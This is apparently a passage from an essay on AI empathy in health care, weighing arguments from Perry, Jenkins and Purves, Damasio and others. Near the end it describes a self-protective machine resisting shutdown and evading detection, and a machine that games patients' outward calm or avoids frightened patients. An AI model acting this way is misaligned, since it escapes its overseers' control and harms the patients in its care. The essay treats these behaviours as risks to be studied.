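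Kennett gives the example of Temple Grandin, who is autistic and built up a mental library of how people had behaved in different circumstances, which she replayed until she could predict what someone would do. A language model learns about emotions from examples in a broadly similar way. Bollard doubts that Grandin's method shows a concern for duty, since she may only have wanted the world to make more sense. Kennett also cites Jim Sinclair, an autistic person who worked out that someone sobbing with grief needed to be touched. Sinclair may have wanted to do the right thing, to do what people normally do, or simply to comfort the person. An observer can't tell which from that one act, or from a single kind reply by a chatbot.

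Bollard's own view is that affective empathy helps people notice when a situation calls for a moral decision. Kant thought that people should not avoid sickrooms, partly because the sympathy they feel there can move them to do what the thought of duty alone might not. A machine might instead notice a patient's distress through emotion recognition. It would still have to treat the distress as a reason to act, and Bollard does not deny that moral agency requires this. Designers therefore have good reason to worry about a machine's aims, but less reason to think it must share people's feelings.

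### What human empathy costs the giver

Even an assistant that chose its actions perfectly might give patients less than a nurse does. In a 2023 article that Tagesson and Stenseke discuss, the psychologist Anat Perry argues that people cannot feel that anyone shares their pain once they know an AI system wrote the words. She adds that human empathy is valuable because it is demanding and limited. Rubin and colleagues, including Perry, explain that people who empathise show that the other person matters by spending time and emotional effort on them. A chatbot's reply takes it essentially no time or effort, and it would respond with comparable enthusiasm to anyone.

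When a nurse gives up time to sit with a patient, the patient gets evidence that the nurse cares. Suppose a nurse who cares about a patient will sit with her for ten minutes 80% of the time, and one who doesn't will do so 20% of the time. If the patient first thinks it equally likely that her nurse does or doesn't care, those ten minutes raise the chance that the nurse cares from 50% to 80%. A program that would stay all night with any patient gives her no such evidence.

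Experiments partly support Perry. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 people read AI-generated replies. According to Harvard's account of one study, replies that emphasised understanding got almost the same ratings whether participants thought they came from a person or an AI system. Replies that emphasised shared feeling or care seemed more empathetic when participants believed a person had written them. This fits people's preference for human empathy when they can choose. But the believed source made little difference to cognitive empathy, the only kind the four-step argument depends on.

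Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient believes. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doubts it, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and more likely to hug someone from another social group. The person hugged would hardly value the hug less because the other person had learned this. This is a good reply to the claim that empathy must be scarce to be valuable, but the person who gave the hug still chose to give it.

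They also suggest that personalised systems could treat one person as more important than anyone else, making their concern seem authentic. On a hospital ward this would be a fault, because it would bring back the favouritism that Bloom objects to in people. The same favouritism would suit a company that wanted to keep people using its companion app. Their evidence that attitudes can change raises a similar worry. In one experiment, people who were led to believe that an AI system had a caring motive found it more empathetic, so a company can increase the impression of care without changing the system.

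Inzlicht, Bloom and colleagues ask whether AI empathy helps people, leaving aside whether it is real. In their informal tests, ChatGPT did not tire, expressed empathy equally for different groups, and did not break rules of fairness to favour the person it was empathising with. Human carers often fail in these ways. But they warn that people who get used to tireless empathy may be disappointed by friends who can offer less, and that people may leave comforting others to machines and get worse at it. They also warn that unconditional empathy could encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner.

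How much it matters that empathy takes effort depends on what the person wants. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* distinguishes an assistant that provides practical help from uses like psychotherapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, where patients do better if they feel truly cared for. People who call crisis helplines mainly want someone to talk to, according to research that Rubin and colleagues cite, and they may not want to talk to a program. Perry's objection is therefore a strong argument against replacing a therapist with AI, but a fairly weak one against using an assistant to explain a biopsy.

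### Jenkins and Purves's dilemma

If the trouble is that machines feel nothing, engineers might try to build one that feels. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that this only exchanges one difficulty for another. Their dilemma can be spelled out like this:

1. An AI system that makes moral decisions either is conscious or is not.
2. If it is not conscious, it lacks capacities such as empathy, which are indispensable when people make moral decisions.
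3. In that case, people cannot rely on its moral decisions.
4. If it is conscious, it may have moral standing, which means that it matters for its own sake.
5. Creating a being with moral standing to do our bidding is wrong, or at least hard to justify.
6. So people face a serious difficulty either way.

The step from 2 to 3 is doubtful because a differently built machine may not need what people need to decide well. Picard's evidence about emotion has the same problem. We would have to test whether a machine decides reliably without empathy. Jenkins and Purves could reply that tests cover only the situations someone has thought of, and that a capacity for feeling might guide people well in the rest. That is a good reason to keep a nurse available, but it doesn't show that a machine without feelings must fail.

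Consciousness would not guarantee good decisions. Psychopaths are conscious but lack empathy, and a conscious AI system might lack it too. Such a system might also be wronged by having to work. But not every conscious system would necessarily have moral standing, since one whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant might have no welfare to protect. Edelman thinks that a conscious being is by default capable of suffering, and that building a human-level conscious AI to serve its makers is equivalent to bringing back slavery.

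Hospitals already depend on nurses, who have moral standing, but nurses choose the job, are paid for it and can resign. A conscious assistant might say that it loved its work, but only because its makers had designed it to. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to AI systems that have moral status and serve willingly. Giving the assistant a real option to refuse would make its position more like a nurse's, but then it might refuse to stop for a frightened patient. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe the general problem that developers must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration.

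We may not know whether a given system is conscious. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, considers systems that might be moral persons or might fall far short of personhood. If a hospital treated such an assistant as a person, it could not delete the assistant to install a better one, and patients might suffer for the sake of something with no interests. But if the hospital treated the assistant as a tool, each upgrade might kill someone. The second risk is more troubling, and it is a strong reason not to build consciousness into a machine whose job doesn't need it.

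### Giving machines something to lose

Some researchers nevertheless want machines to be vulnerable. In Crable's article, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio says that an empathetic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself. In 2019, he and Kingson Man proposed giving machines internal variables that represent their own "health". Good actions would keep these variables in balance, and bad ones would upset them. Both men also worked with Christov-Moore and others on a 2023 article about preventing antisocial robots, which presented a pathway to artificial empathy.

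Yoshida and Man's simulation is a simple example of the approach. They call an agent vulnerable when its condition affects its ability to look after itself, so that recovery gets harder as its condition worsens. In one version, two agents move around a field, and either can lose so much energy that it cannot move until the other feeds it. With a shared drive, an agent learned to bring food to its stranded partner.

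But an agent with needs of its own will sometimes put them first. When both agents in the food-sharing game are Low, the possessor reduces its drive by about 2.9 if it eats and by only half as much if it passes the food, so over a single step it does better to eat. A hospital robot built this way would recharge itself before helping a patient whose need was equally great. Its designers could give the patient's need a weight above 1, or they could avoid the conflict by giving the robot no stake in its own condition, though it would still need power to help anyone.

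A machine that protects its own integrity may also resist being switched off. Crable warns that threatening an AI system with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection, and a built-in concern for its own survival could have the same effect. A machine that shares patients' distress, but has to estimate it from outward signs, can also reduce its own distress by making patients *look* calm or by avoiding frightened ones, as people sometimes avoid visiting a dying relative.

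Having feelings would not automatically help a machine understand people. In Yoshida and Man's study, the possessor agent learned how its own energy levels produced its expressions, then used that knowledge to interpret its partner's expressions. This worked because the researchers had given both agents the same way of expressing their states. Knowing what a low battery feels like would teach a machine very little about how a person feels while waiting for a biopsy result.

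The proposal also leads back to Jenkins and Purves's dilemma. If the "health" variables involve no experience, the machine still feels nothing, which won't satisfy those who say empathy requires feeling. If they involve experience, the machine's makers have given it the capacity to suffer in order to make it behave better.

### What the objections deny

Misselhorn's definition implies that a machine that only reads emotions does not have empathy, and Perry's argument implies that it does not have the kind people most want. Both could be right even if the machine always chose well. Other objections are that the machine would miss what matters to patients, would have no reason to help them, and could not make reliable moral decisions without being conscious. These objections imply that it would not act well, and they can be tested, at least in part. A separate objection is that people would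 be wrong to use a conscious machine, however well it treated patients.

Whether a machine deserves trust depends on more than its test results. Montemayor and colleagues argue that simulated empathy is manipulative because it makes people feel that someone is in tune with them when nobody is. The danger is greatest for people with dementia, who may believe that the care is real. Competent adults who know they are talking to a program can use it as something like a smart journal, but Montemayor and colleagues would call that "AI feedback on emotions", not empathy. They fear that calling it empathy would help health systems justify paying for fewer hours of human care. Inzlicht and colleagues view AI empathy much more favorably, but they agree that using it without telling people is dishonest.

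Trust also requires someone to be accountable for what happens. *Why care resists coding* (2026) argues that care depends on mutual vulnerability, which current medical AI does not share, and that such systems are not answerable to patients as clinicians are. It mainly objects to AI that replaces staff in dealing with patients. AI that supports clinicians can be acceptable if the clinicians remain responsible for interpreting its results and talking to the patient. An assistant can meet that condition by telling a nurse that a patient may be frightened, but not if it comforts the patient itself without telling anyone.
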